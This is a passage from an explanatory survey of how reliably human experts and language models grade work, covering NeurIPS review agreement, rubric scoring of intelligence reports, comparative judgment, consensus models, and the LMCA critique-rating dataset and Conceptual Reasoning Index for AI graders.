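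Those results correspond to kappas of about 0.33 and 0.35. The 2021 figure slightly overstates agreement because it counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without them, kappa is about 0.31. The committees agreed least about which papers were outstanding. One picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only 3 were on both lists.

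Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people in charge of the disputed papers what had happened. In 48 per cent of responses they said that the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45 per cent they stood by their own committee, and in only 7 per cent they thought the other committee was right. Some disputes had an answer, because one committee had found an incorrect proof or close earlier work that the other had missed. But on 24 papers each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite verdicts. Anyone who saw only one set of reviews for such a paper would have had every reason to think the verdict was clear.

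For the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence used a statistical model to divide each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + this reviewer's general harshness or leniency + this reviewer's own view of this paper

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so general harshness explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in scores. After the researchers removed it, about half of the remaining variation was opinion that the other reviewers did not share.

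They also counted the papers' citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers they could trace, scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Among rejected papers, those with higher scores tended to receive more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure of influence, and a correlation is harder to detect among papers that all scored well. Still, the finding fits the disagreement in 2021 about which papers were outstanding. Graders may be more reliable at identifying failed arguments than at ranking the rest.

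### Standards for intelligence reports

After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken reports about Iraqi weapons, US intelligence agencies adopted written standards for analysis. Assessors use an official rubric to score reports against these standards. For *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues tested whether people who use the rubric give the same scores. They recruited 15 people with experience of marking essays who held or were studying for research degrees, mostly in the humanities. After two hours of training and practice together, all 15 scored the same 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems. The eight criteria included explaining uncertainty, considering alternatives and arguing clearly and logically.

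A single rater's reliability was 0.37, which is poor and close to the figure for journal referees. Averaging the scores of three raters raised it to 0.61, and averaging all 15 raised it to 0.90. Dropping the criterion about charts and other visual information helped almost as much as doubling the number of raters, raising reliability from 0.61 to 0.76 with three raters.

In discussions afterwards, the raters complained of "box-ticking", because the rubric gave marks for the presence of a feature whether or not it contributed to the reasoning. One said that the rubric "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". Another described a report that scored highly without addressing the question. A report that gave a probability without explaining it could score higher than one that tried to explain it and made a mistake.

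If the rubric rewards headings, fifteen people who follow it carefully will all reward headings, and their agreement on headings will count toward the reliability of 0.90. Marcoci and colleagues say they tested whether raters agree, not whether the scores measure good reasoning. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, suspect that the scores may not. They argue that agencies took their standards from respected insiders without testing them, and that some current practices may well make analysis worse. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test.

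### The order of reading

A grader's verdict can also depend on what they read just before. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman presented hypothetical moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. One pair was the trolley problem and a version in which the bystander would have to push someone in front of the trolley. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

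In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman told some participants to pause and consider different versions of a case before answering. This did not reduce the effect, and the effect was no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue. Participants in both studies judged cases rather than graded arguments, so the results do not show that philosophers grade arguments unreliably. But many arguments in ethics rest on a premise about such a case, and a grader has to decide whether the premise is reasonable.

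Morin and colleagues saw something similar among English examiners, who kept comparing each answer with the previous one although exam boards tell them not to. Such effects make graders disagree if they read in different orders, and can make them agree for no good reason if they all read in the same order. Marcoci and colleagues therefore put the reports in random order.

### Comparing essays and averaging grades

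One proposed remedy is to stop asking graders for marks. In comparative judgment, which goes back to work by the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s, a judge reads two essays and says only which is better. Many judges do this for many pairs, and a statistical model then finds a position for each essay on a common scale. In the usual model, if essays A and B have positions a and b, then

P(a judge prefers A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

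A judge would prefer the higher-placed of two essays about 73 per cent of the time if they are one unit apart on the scale, and about 88 per cent of the time if they are two units apart. Judges do not need to agree on what deserves a 7, so a harsh judge and a lenient one can give identical answers.

This removes differences in harshness, but judges can still value different things. If most graders resemble the NeurIPS reviewers, harshness explains only a small part of their disagreement. Ofqual's *Opportunities for improving quality of marking* (2018) reports a study in which ordinary marking, comparative judgment and ranking several essays at once all produced very similar orders. That is reassuring about ordinary marking, and it gives exam boards little reason to expect comparisons to produce a better order.

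Supporters of the method have reported reliabilities above 0.9, but critics dispute how to interpret them. Many of these figures come from adaptive versions, in which software pairs essays that seem close in quality to avoid wasting judgments on obvious mismatches. Tom Bramley, a researcher at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, showed with simulations that this can inflate the usual reliability statistic, even when the simulated judges choose at random. If an essay wins its first few comparisons by luck, the software then pairs it mostly with other early winners and rarely with essays placed far below it. Later comparisons therefore do little to correct the mistake, and the statistic counts the resulting spread as real differences in quality. Researchers can avoid this by choosing pairs at random. They can also have two separate groups of judges compare the same essays and check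 whether the groups produce the same order.

Averaging several independent grades is simpler. If a single grader has reliability r, the average of k graders has reliability

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With the correlation of 0.31 from the 1961 essay study, the average grade from three readers would have a reliability of about 0.57. Nine readers would reach 0.80, and 20 would reach 0.90. The formula also predicts the 0.90 that Marcoci and colleagues found for 15 raters. Averaging works because graders' individual preferences tend to cancel out, but it cannot remove a preference that all the graders share.

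### Working out who the good graders are

An average counts a careless grader as much as a careful one. Consensus models try to do better by estimating each grader's competence from how well they agree with the others. A simple version assumes that every question has a correct yes-or-no answer. Each grader either knows it, with a probability D that measures their competence, or tosses a coin. If two graders both know the answer, they agree for certain, and otherwise they agree half the time. So for graders 1 and 2,

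2 × (share of questions on which they agree) − 1 = D₁ × D₂

Three graders give three such equations with three unknowns. Suppose graders 1 and 2 agree on 86 per cent of questions, 1 and 3 on 72.5 per cent, and 2 and 3 on 70 per cent. The products are then 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40, and the only competences that fit are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The model finds these values without an answer key and can then give the first grader's votes more weight when it estimates the answers.

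Susan Weller and N. Clay Mann applied a model of this kind to medical diagnosis in *Assessing Rater Performance without a "Gold Standard" Using Consensus Theory* (1997). Raters examined X-rays of elbows, and Weller and Mann compared the model's estimates with follow-up data. When the raters were highly competent, the model accurately estimated both their competence and the correct diagnoses. Michael Lee and colleagues extended the idea to rankings in *Inferring Expertise in Knowledge and Prediction Ranking Tasks* (2012). They asked people to put things in order, such as American holidays by date, and estimated each person's expertise from the rankings alone. These estimates predicted accuracy better than people's own ratings of how much they knew.

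These tests were possible because questions about elbows and holidays have an answer key. People who know the date of Thanksgiving give the same answer, while people who don't know it make different mistakes. The models require a single correct answer and errors that are independent of one another, and either condition can fail in grading philosophy. The 1961 readers belonged to five schools of thought, and a model that assumes one standard would give the highest competence scores to readers from the largest school. If most graders have the same teacher or the same weakness for confident prose, the model will count their agreement as knowledge and give a low score to a grader who is right when nearly everyone else is fooled.

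### From agreement to quality

Graders who share a bias can agree closely and still be poor judges of reasoning. Suppose that each mark is the sum of the quality of the reasoning, the polish of the prose and the grader's own quirks. Let quality and polish be unrelated, each with a variance of 1, and let the quirks have a variance of 2. A single grader then has a reliability of 0.5, which is better than most of the human graders described above. The average of nine graders has a reliability of 0.90 but correlates only 0.67 with quality. Adding more graders cannot raise this correlation above 0.71, because they all reward polish. Cortes and Lawrence point out that some inconsistency can be useful when reviewers make mistakes, because it keeps the same kind of paper from losing every time.

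Low agreement can also mislead, because it doesn't always mean that someone has judged badly. Imagine two graders who both see exactly how rigorous and how original every paper is. One gives rigour 80 per cent of the weight and originality 20 per cent, and the other does the reverse. If the two qualities vary equally and independently, their marks will correlate at only 0.47. Some researchers therefore think that editors should not aim for high agreement. Bornmann and colleagues quote John Bailar, who took too much agreement as a sign that editors had picked reviewers who were too alike, and Liv Langfeldt, who argued that a panel may disagree because it represents many views of what good research is. Both may be right, but their argument could be used to excuse any amount of disagreement. Reviewers also disagree because some of them miss errors, as happened with the papers with an incorrect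 proof that only one NeurIPS committee noticed.

Patterns of agreement can help to separate these explanations. If shared training were the main source of agreement, lawyers should agree most with other lawyers, and scientists with other scientists. In the study by Diederich and colleagues, readers in each profession agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with others in their own profession. This counts against professional training as the main source, although educated people of every profession may share a taste for correct spelling. The English teachers may also have graded more consistently, which would make everyone's grades correlate better with theirs.

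Graders can also give separate marks for separate qualities, as Cortes and Lawrence recommend for conference papers. The two imaginary graders would then agree on the marks for rigour and originality, showing that they differed only over how to weight them. But each criterion has to describe something that matters to the argument. The intelligence rubric also had separate criteria, and its raters still found themselves giving marks for headings.

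## Can experts grade an AI's arguments while disputing the conclusions?

Doctors graded a computer program alongside human physicians as early as the 1970s. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University, recommended antibiotics for serious infections, often before anyone had identified the organism. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a test in which MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student prescribed treatment for ten difficult meningitis cases. Eight specialists from other institutions marked these prescriptions, along with the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing who had written them or that any came from a program. The specialists accepted 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions. The five Stanford faculty members averaged 55.5 per cent, and the student scored 30.

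In two earlier studies, the graders knew they were assessing a program. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, an account by MYCIN's developers, the graders approved about 75 per cent of its advice each time, and some of their comments were really about computers in medicine. One grader thought the computer lacked an adequate sense of how sick a patient was. The developers had hoped for 90 per cent approval. They learned that specialists did not reach 90 per cent either only from the blind study, which included human prescribers.

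Even in the blind study, pairs of graders agreed on only 59 per cent of judgments on average. Chance alone would have produced about 50 per cent agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance, was roughly 0.18, similar to that of journal referees. The graders were also marking conclusions. Each first wrote their own prescription and then compared the others with it. For one patient, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone. Four graders had prescribed the same, while another four had added a second drug and rejected MYCIN's choice.

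A philosopher who graded essays by whether she agreed with their conclusions would mark down everyone from a rival school of thought. Most tests of language models on moral questions have the same weakness. Snoswell and colleagues found that 52 of the 69 papers they surveyed compared models' verdicts with a reference answer, while only 10 assessed whether the verdicts were reasonable.

### Grading critiques in context

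Cooper and colleagues designed a dataset called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) so that raters would not have to settle the question under debate. They collected short texts that defend a position, and experts rated critiques of those texts. The version they described in September 2025 has 951 critiques of 442 positions, on subjects including AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques.

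The project depends on the thesis that people can grade an argument more easily, and with less dispute, than a conclusion, especially if they know what the argument is responding to. For example, suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever produces the most good overall. Bob might object that our intuitions about the trolley problem depend on more than consequences. He might also object that utilitarianism runs into trouble when the amounts of good are infinite.

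People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that the objection about intuitions is more central and the one about infinity is harder to argue with. They can also agree that the infinity objection becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice has said she is discussing only finite cases, and that Bob deserves little credit for repeating the point about trolleys if she has already answered it. Raters need Alice's text in front of them to make these judgments.

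Cooper and colleagues support the thesis by pointing out that few of philosophy's big debates have been settled, yet both sides often accept that the same arguments are important. Textbooks therefore mostly teach arguments. This gives the thesis some support, but it is easier to agree that an argument is important than to agree that it works. Some famous arguments are important because philosophers cannot agree on what is wrong with them.

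### Seven scores

Raters give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1.

| Score | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument |
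| Single issue | Whether it concentrates on one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

Under several of the rules, a critique gets no credit for merely sounding like an argument. A critique of dualism, the view that mind and body are distinct, has a strength of 0 if it says only that most philosophers reject the view. A critique that says a position "does not justify its claims" without giving details should also generally get 0. A complaint that the position ignores "the nuanced complexities of the issue" adds nothing unless the critic names some of them. If someone recommends a policy for one advantage, the reply that it might have disadvantages gets no credit, because anyone who holds the position already knows that. Raters call such a point "priced in".

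LMCA's raters start from how much a critique damages the position. Good writing adds little to the overall score. Together with insight, it might raise a middling score from 0.5 to 0.6. In the study of intelligence reports, by contrast, raters had to reward headings even when the headings added nothing to the reasoning.

They measure that damage by multiplying strength by centrality. If someone finds a position completely convincing, a critique with centrality 0.5 and strength 0.5 should reduce their confidence by a quarter. A critic cannot raise the product by adding a failed attack on a more important claim. Suppose a critique fully refutes a minor claim, so its centrality is 0.2, its strength is 1, and the product is 0.2. If the critic adds a useless objection to the main claim, centrality rises to 1, but strength falls to 0.2 because the critique now refutes only a fifth of what it attacks,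 so the product is still 0.2.

Multiplying centrality by strength also removes a common ambiguity. Suppose a critic proves that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, fails a criterion that the critic says every voting system should meet. The criterion turns out not to matter much. One rater may take the target to be the claim that approval voting meets all the important criteria, and give high centrality and low strength. Another may take the target to be the claim that it meets this criterion, and give low centrality and high strength. The two raters agree about the critique, and their products will be about the same. Cooper and colleagues found this ambiguity so often that they stopped trying to reconcile the two scores separately.

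### Aunt Dahlia again

Separate scores can also help to locate a grader's mistake. Three experts and Claude Opus 4 gave these scores to the failed objection in the Aunt Dahlia example, that the premise about her belief already contains an "ought":

| Score | Three experts | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Clarity | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
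| Dead weight | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 |

The model matched the experts on every score a reader can give without working out whether the objection succeeds. It differed from them on strength and correctness, and therefore on the overall score. Its explanation included the relevant distinction. It granted that the premise is "grammatically descriptive", but then said that it "smuggles in normative content" through what Aunt Dahlia believes.

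Arguments of this kind often hide an "ought" in a premise, but the model made this familiar complaint about the wrong one. The "ought" here is in the premise that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.

Cooper and colleagues call the failure fairly typical, because the model reached a wrong verdict "without actually thinking very much". They found that models reasoned more thoroughly when the prompt included examples, which prevented some but not all of these errors.

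The experts did not need to agree on whether an "ought" can ever follow from an "is". A philosopher who thinks it can, by some other route, should still give this critique a 0. But this case is close to a logic exercise, and an expert could probably explain the error to a doubter in a few minutes. Many philosophical arguments depend on intuitions or how much weight to give a consideration, and experts have more room to disagree about those.

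### Eight hours of discussion

To find out how well raters agree, four people rated the same 52 critiques of 19 positions, and two more rated 43 and 23 of them. None of them saw the others' ratings at first. They then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They were supposed to change a rating only for reasons to do with the argument, not just because the others disagreed. This rule discourages the deference that exam markers often show to a senior examiner, although nobody can be sure how well the raters followed it.

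Cooper and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, with half the weight on the overall score. The raters' average distance from the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. Ratings from OpenAI's GPT-5, the best model they tested, were 0.169 away. The comparison somewhat favors the human raters, because their own ratings went into the average.

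Most of the large disagreements arose because raters had read the position or the critique differently, or expected different amounts of detail from a refutation. Some disagreements about correctness arose only because a rater had misjudged by eye what share of the statements were true. Discussion brought the raters' scores to within 0.3 of one another in nearly all cases.

Raters disagreed about whether one critique's conclusion was right, which made it a direct test of the thesis. They still largely agreed on how strong the critique was, as the thesis predicts, but this is only one critique, and the raters had discussed it.

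Three disagreements remained large. In one, raters still found each other's interpretations implausible. Another concerned a critique of the position that poverty does not reduce freedom, because only active interference by others can. The critic compared a person born without legs with a person whose government removed their legs at birth, and argued that it would be odd to call one free to walk and the other unfree. Four raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, depending on how compelling they found the comparison.

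The third concerned a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critic replied that people have a right to choose where they live. Overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, because the raters disagreed about whether someone who proposed forced relocation would already have taken that right into account.

The raters also found it harder to assign precise scores between about 0.2 and 0.8. When they disagreed by less than 0.3 in that range, they sometimes could not find a concrete reason. Disagreements near the ends of the scale, even between 0.01 and 0.1, usually had a clear reason. The NeurIPS committees were likewise better at identifying poor papers than at ranking good ones.

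### Scoring a model as a grader

Once experts have rated the critiques, researchers can test how well a language model grades them by measuring how far its scores are from the experts'. This can reward caution. If the true scores are all 0 or 1 and a model picks the right one 80 per cent of the time, it will have a lower mean squared error if it answers 0.2 instead of 0 and 0.8 instead of 1. By mean squared error, only a few of the leading models of 2025 did better than giving every critique the average score, a little over 0.3.

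Cooper and colleagues therefore also looked at whether models put critiques of the same position in the right order. For each pair of critiques,

- the loss is 0 if the model prefers the one that the expert prefers
- the loss is the gap between the expert's two overall scores if the model prefers the other one
- the loss is half that gap if the model rates them equally

They averaged the losses over the pairs for each position, and then over positions. Suppose an expert gives three critiques 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and a model gives them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2. The model reverses the top two, so its loss on that pair is 0.3, the gap between the expert's scores. It orders the other two pairs correctly, so its average loss is 0.1. The loss is therefore small when a model reverses two critiques that the expert thought almost equally good.

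GPT-5 had an average loss of 0.080 and Claude Opus 4 had 0.099, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. The weakest models did no better than guessing. A company's newer and larger models generally did better than its older and smaller ones, but letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and that the training does not carry over.

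### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

By August 2026 LMCA had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combined it with two smaller tests. ACCoRD measures whether a model's probabilities and preferences are logically consistent, and DTBench consists of multiple-choice questions about decision theory. LMCA makes up 60 per cent of the index and the other two tests 20 per cent each.

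According to the research group Epoch AI, the LMCA part of the index is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Even a perfect grader would not score 100, because the experts' ratings contain some noise. The researchers estimate from the agreement between raters that the highest achievable correlation is about 0.85.

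If the errors in the ratings are random, the highest correlation a perfect grader can reach with them is the square root of the ratings' reliability. A ceiling of 0.85 implies a reliability of about 0.72, compared with 0.37 for a single rater of intelligence reports. The rubric and the narrower task may explain some of the difference. The material may too, because reliability depends on how much the pieces of work differ in quality, and LMCA contains many bad critiques that are easy to tell from good ones.

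The ceiling for the whole index follows from the weights. A perfect model should score about 85 on LMCA and about 100 on the other two tests, so its total would be

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

On August 10, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 ± 2.1. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expected them to start nearing LMCA's upper limit within about a year. Anthropic staff helped build the index, which an Anthropic model leads, but many of the same people had ranked OpenAI's GPT-5 first in 2025.

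The index tests only how well a model grades arguments written by other people and models, along with the two smaller tests. Opus 5's total of 73.6 therefore doesn't mean that it can construct arguments about four-fifths as well as is possible. A model could also gain points by becoming more consistent without grading arguments any better. The researchers have also had one model write a new critique and another grade it. The grader used the rubric and critiques that experts had already rated. They report that the grades are fairly accurate and hope to add such a test to the index.

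They built the index because they want AI systems to get better at the kind of argument needed to plan how to reduce AI risks. The LessWrong contributor williawa opposes this aim in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (2026), arguing that current systems are safe largely because they are weak at such reasoning.

### Whose judgment is the standard?

There is some evidence that LMCA measures more than how well a model predicts one person's opinions, even though Emery Cooper rated all but 5 of the 951 critiques in 2025 and all but 16 of the 1,461 in 2026. On the critiques they shared with Cooper, three colleagues' ratings were between 0.139 and 0.159 away from Cooper's first ratings, by the distance measure used in the rating test. GPT-5, the best model, was between 0.204 and 0.211 away on the same critiques. The colleagues had done their own rating and still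 agreed with Cooper more than GPT-5 did, so they must have been responding to something besides Cooper's personal taste.

The raters may still have similar tastes in arguments, since they were four of the dataset's five authors and two people the authors thanked for their help, and they used a rubric that members of the group had designed. This matters most for judgments about what a reader already knows. For example, one position in the dataset is that choosing an embryo that will be deaf is morally like deafening a newborn. The critic replies with a person-affecting view, on which an act can be wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. Many people find such views plausible at first, but there are well-known arguments against them. Raters had to decide how much those arguments should count against the critique when neither the position nor the critique mentioned them, and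 they did not always agree.

Philosophers from another tradition might agree with each other just as closely but consider different arguments well known. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. They could recruit people known to disagree, such as committed utilitarians and committed opponents of utilitarianism, rather than more raters from the same circle. They could then see whether these people's ratings of critiques differ less than their views do.

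Blinding is harder with arguments than with prescriptions. Yu and colleagues could put every prescription into the same format, so the drug and dose gave few clues about who had chosen them. The prose of a critique can reveal more about its source. Cooper and colleagues hid the source of each critique from the raters, but say it was often obvious when a language model had written one. A rater who expects little from such a critique may give it less thought.

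The models being tested could also use style as a shortcut. Most of the weak critiques came from language models, while the researchers' own long critiques were nearly always strong. A model could therefore do well by learning to recognise the researchers' prose, in which case the grader would only be imitating good judgement. One remedy would be to compare only critiques from the same source, but few positions in the 2025 dataset had a good spread of strong and weak critiques even without that restriction.

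The ratings are also not completely independent of the models. Emery Cooper rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the best LLM judges and changed some. Seeing the models' judgments added relatively little to the benefit of rechecking, but any mistaken change toward the models' ratings would make the models look better. The choice of critiques probably has the opposite effect, because the researchers deliberately added many on which the best LLM judges disagreed. Scores on LMCA may therefore understate how well models would grade ordinary critiques.

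Critiques can also be right by accident. The raters found that language models sometimes made a correct point and then continued in a way that showed they had not understood it. Under the rubric, adding a bad example to a good argument lowers its correctness score but usually doesn't affect its strength score. This makes sense for finding out whether a position has a problem, since the problem is real whoever noticed it, but it makes less sense as a test of skill. Raters also tended to read an obvious good objection into vague text that only hinted at it, and they disagreed about how much credit to give it. Cooper and colleagues suggest using positions whose critics have to spell out more of the argument, because vague text is then harder to mistake for sophisticated text.

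### Philosophers who raised the bar

Even a careful grader's standards can change. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a three-year study in which Yibo Meng and colleagues interviewed 16 philosophy scholars about AI and asked them to assess anonymised answers to philosophical questions. The scholars first resisted AI, then accepted it as a tool, and finally objected to it on principle, citing understanding, embodiment and responsibility. They increasingly recognised the models' formal competence, but they also drew sharper limits around what they would count as genuinely philosophical thinking.

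When the participants graded blind, however, they credited AI answers with kinds of originality usually associated with human philosophers. Meng and colleagues think the participants had failed to update their expectations as the technology improved. Weinberg says one possible explanation is that they were moving the goalposts. Meng and colleagues also suggest that the study led the participants to think harder about what philosophy is. Weinberg suspects that both explanations are partly true.

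The interviews and the blind grades do not have to conflict, because a philosopher can think that a text is original and also that the system that wrote it did not understand the question. The participants would be inconsistent only if they denied that the text itself was good after learning its source. With 16 participants, the study is too small to show how common any of these attitudes is among philosophers. But it suggests a problem with comparing grades from different years. If standards rise as models improve, a model's grades can stay the same while its work gets better. Graders can check for this by re-marking some old answers mixed in with new ones.

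The first AI Philosophy Competition, organised by Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, is an attempt to grade whole essays. Entrants could submit up to three original essays by October 31, 2026. AI had to write most of each essay, though people could give some guidance, and entrants had to explain how they produced it. The judges include David Chalmers, known for work on consciousness, and the moral philosopher Hilary Greaves. Two other judges, Kenny Easwaran and Daniel Greco, had described weak journal submissions that they suspected AI had written. The results are due at the end of January 2027.

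The judges work on a wider range of subjects than LMCA's raters, and an essay has to sustain an argument, which a short critique does not. But the judges know that AI did most of the work on every entry, just as the graders in the early MYCIN studies knew they were assessing a program. The competition has no human essays for comparison, and somebody will win first prize even if all the entries are bad. The judges' comments on the best essays may therefore be more informative than the ranking. The entrants' reports on their methods should also help, because an excellent essay is better evidence of a model's skill if the entrant only gave the model a topic than if the entrant picked the essay from 500 drafts.

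## Does consistency reveal skill?

Researchers can test a grader without comparing them to anyone else by giving them the same work twice. If a teacher gives an essay 72 in March and 45 in June, at least one of those marks is probably wrong, whatever the essay deserves. Similarly, if two of a person's answers contradict each other, researchers can tell without an answer key that at least one is wrong.

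### Discrimination divided by inconsistency

Consistency alone is easy to achieve, because a grader who gives every essay 60 will never change a mark. In 2003 the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a measure that also takes account of how well a judge tells cases apart. A good judge responds differently to different cases and similarly to similar ones. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index divides the first property by failures of the second:

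CWS = discrimination ÷ inconsistency

For numerical marks, discrimination is usually measured by the mean square between cases, which is large when cases get very different average marks. Inconsistency is measured by the mean square between repeated marks for the same case.

Suppose a judge marks three essays twice and gives them 80 and 82, 60 and 58, and 40 and 42.

- The essays' averages are 81, 59 and 41, and the overall average is 60.33. The squared distances of the three averages from 60.33 add up to 802.67. We multiply by 2, because each essay has two marks, and divide by 2, which is one less than the number of essays. Discrimination is therefore 802.67.
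- Every mark is 1 away from its essay's average, so the six squared distances add up to 6. We divide by 3, one for each repeated mark, and inconsistency is 2.
- The index is 802.67 ÷ 2, or about 401.

If the judge had picked marks at random, the two mean squares would be equal on average, so 401 is a very high score.

Suppose the essays are about 2,000, 1,500 and 1,000 words long, and another judge gives one mark for every 25 words, estimating the length by eye. This judge's marks are 79 and 81, 59 and 61, and 39 and 41, which gives an index of 400. A judge who counted the words exactly would give the same marks both times, so inconsistency would be zero and the index infinite. Even a judge who reversed the first judge's marks, giving around 80 to the worst essay and 40 to the best, would have an index of 401.

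Weiss and Shanteau accepted that an irrelevant feature can inflate the index in this way. They presented a high score as necessary but not sufficient for expertise.

### Sums, putts and pilots

To find out how much skill the index captures, researchers have tried it on tasks with correct answers. In one experiment, 20 students saw pairs of numbers for a few seconds and added or multiplied them in their heads, doing every problem twice. Students with higher CWS scores tended to be closer to the right answers, with a rank correlation of 0.46. In another, 12 experienced golfers putted at a target from different distances. Their CWS scores were calculated only from how far the ball rolled, without using the target's position, and had a rank correlation of 0.68 with their accuracy.

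These correlations are moderate, and a simpler method did better for golf. The distance of each golfer's putts from the group's average putt had a 0.89 correlation with accuracy. The average of a group of good golfers is close to the right distance, so it makes a fair substitute for an answer key. The CWS index is more useful when there is reason to think the whole group is wrong.

The students and golfers also knew nothing about the index. They were trying to be accurate, and accurate people are consistent as a side effect. The correlations would probably have been lower if the participants had been trying to score well on the index.

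In simulations of air traffic control, CWS scores fell when researchers added planes. The scores also kept rising with training after cruder measures, such as the number of accidents, had stopped improving. But the researchers had to decide which behaviour to put into the formula, a choice that someone who didn't understand air traffic control might have got wrong. They eventually settled on how long planes took to pass through a sector.

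The index did worse in a study of how people judge dangerous weather. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins (2009), in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in flying scenarios. Scores on the index did not differ significantly between the three groups and were unrelated to flight experience. The qualified pilots discriminated most between scenarios, but the geography students were the most consistent.

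Memory may explain part of this result, since a person who remembers giving a scenario a 7 can give it another 7 without judging it again. Pauley and colleagues ran a second study with an added task meant to reduce reliance on memory, and this time the index did track flight experience. But the second study also differed from the first by including only qualified pilots. Flight experience is also an imperfect measure of skill at judging weather, because some pilots may fly for years without improving.

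Essays are easier to remember than weather scenarios, so a teacher who marks one twice in a week may recall the first mark. Waiting six months makes this less likely, but by then the teacher may have learned something that justifies a different mark. The index would count the change as inconsistency.

### Probabilities that cannot all be right

Logic supplies another kind of test, which doesn't require asking anything twice. For any two claims A and B,

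P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

because A is true whenever A and B are both true. Suppose someone says there is a 30 per cent chance that fish are conscious, and a 45 per cent chance that fish are conscious and it is wrong to farm them. We don't know whether fish are conscious, but we do know that at least one of these numbers is wrong.

We can measure the mistake with a bet. Suppose this person will buy or sell, at their own stated odds, tickets that pay £1 if a claim is true. We buy a ticket on fish being conscious for 30p and sell them one on the combined claim for 45p, which leaves us 15p ahead. If both claims are true, we collect £1 and pay out £1. If fish are conscious but farming them is fine, we collect £1 and pay nothing. If fish are not conscious, neither ticket pays, so we make at least 15p in every case.

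A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that such a set exists exactly when the stated probabilities do not fit any probability distribution. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the guaranteed profit per pound staked. Here we staked £2 in all, counting the full £1 on each ticket, so the profit is 7.5p per pound. This also equals the smallest change that would make the probabilities coherent, since moving both to 37.5 per cent changes each by 7.5 points.

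The test works even though nobody will ever settle the bet about fish, which makes it attractive for conceptual questions. ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), one of the two smaller tests in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, is based on this idea. Cooper and colleagues had language models write close to 14,000 consistency constraints of 18 types. Each constraint links several questions that ask for probabilities or an order of preference. One instance of a model might give P(A) while another gives P(A and B), so neither can adjust its answer to fit the other's.

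An automated process checked all the constraints, but the index includes only the 567 that the researchers also checked and approved. Human checking matters because philosophers often disagree about what follows from what. If a constraint treats one view as implying another when it doesn't, a model that correctly distinguishes the two will lose points.

In August 2026 the best models still scored well below the maximum of 100 on ACCoRD, and Cooper and colleagues were very uncertain when models would reach it. By contrast, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 98 per cent of the questions in DTBench, the multiple-choice test about decision theory. So models that could answer nearly every question about decision theory still gave inconsistent opinions on conceptual issues.

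### Does inconsistency predict inaccuracy?

A strong reasoner can still contradict itself. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's evaluations of the equivalent boards, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 20 per cent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. In each of the latter cases, Leela must have been badly wrong about at least one board. It became more consistent when it searched further ahead.

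Fluri and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models on questions about the future:

- Negation: the probabilities that an event will and will not happen should add up to 1.
- Paraphrase: rewording a question should not change the answer.
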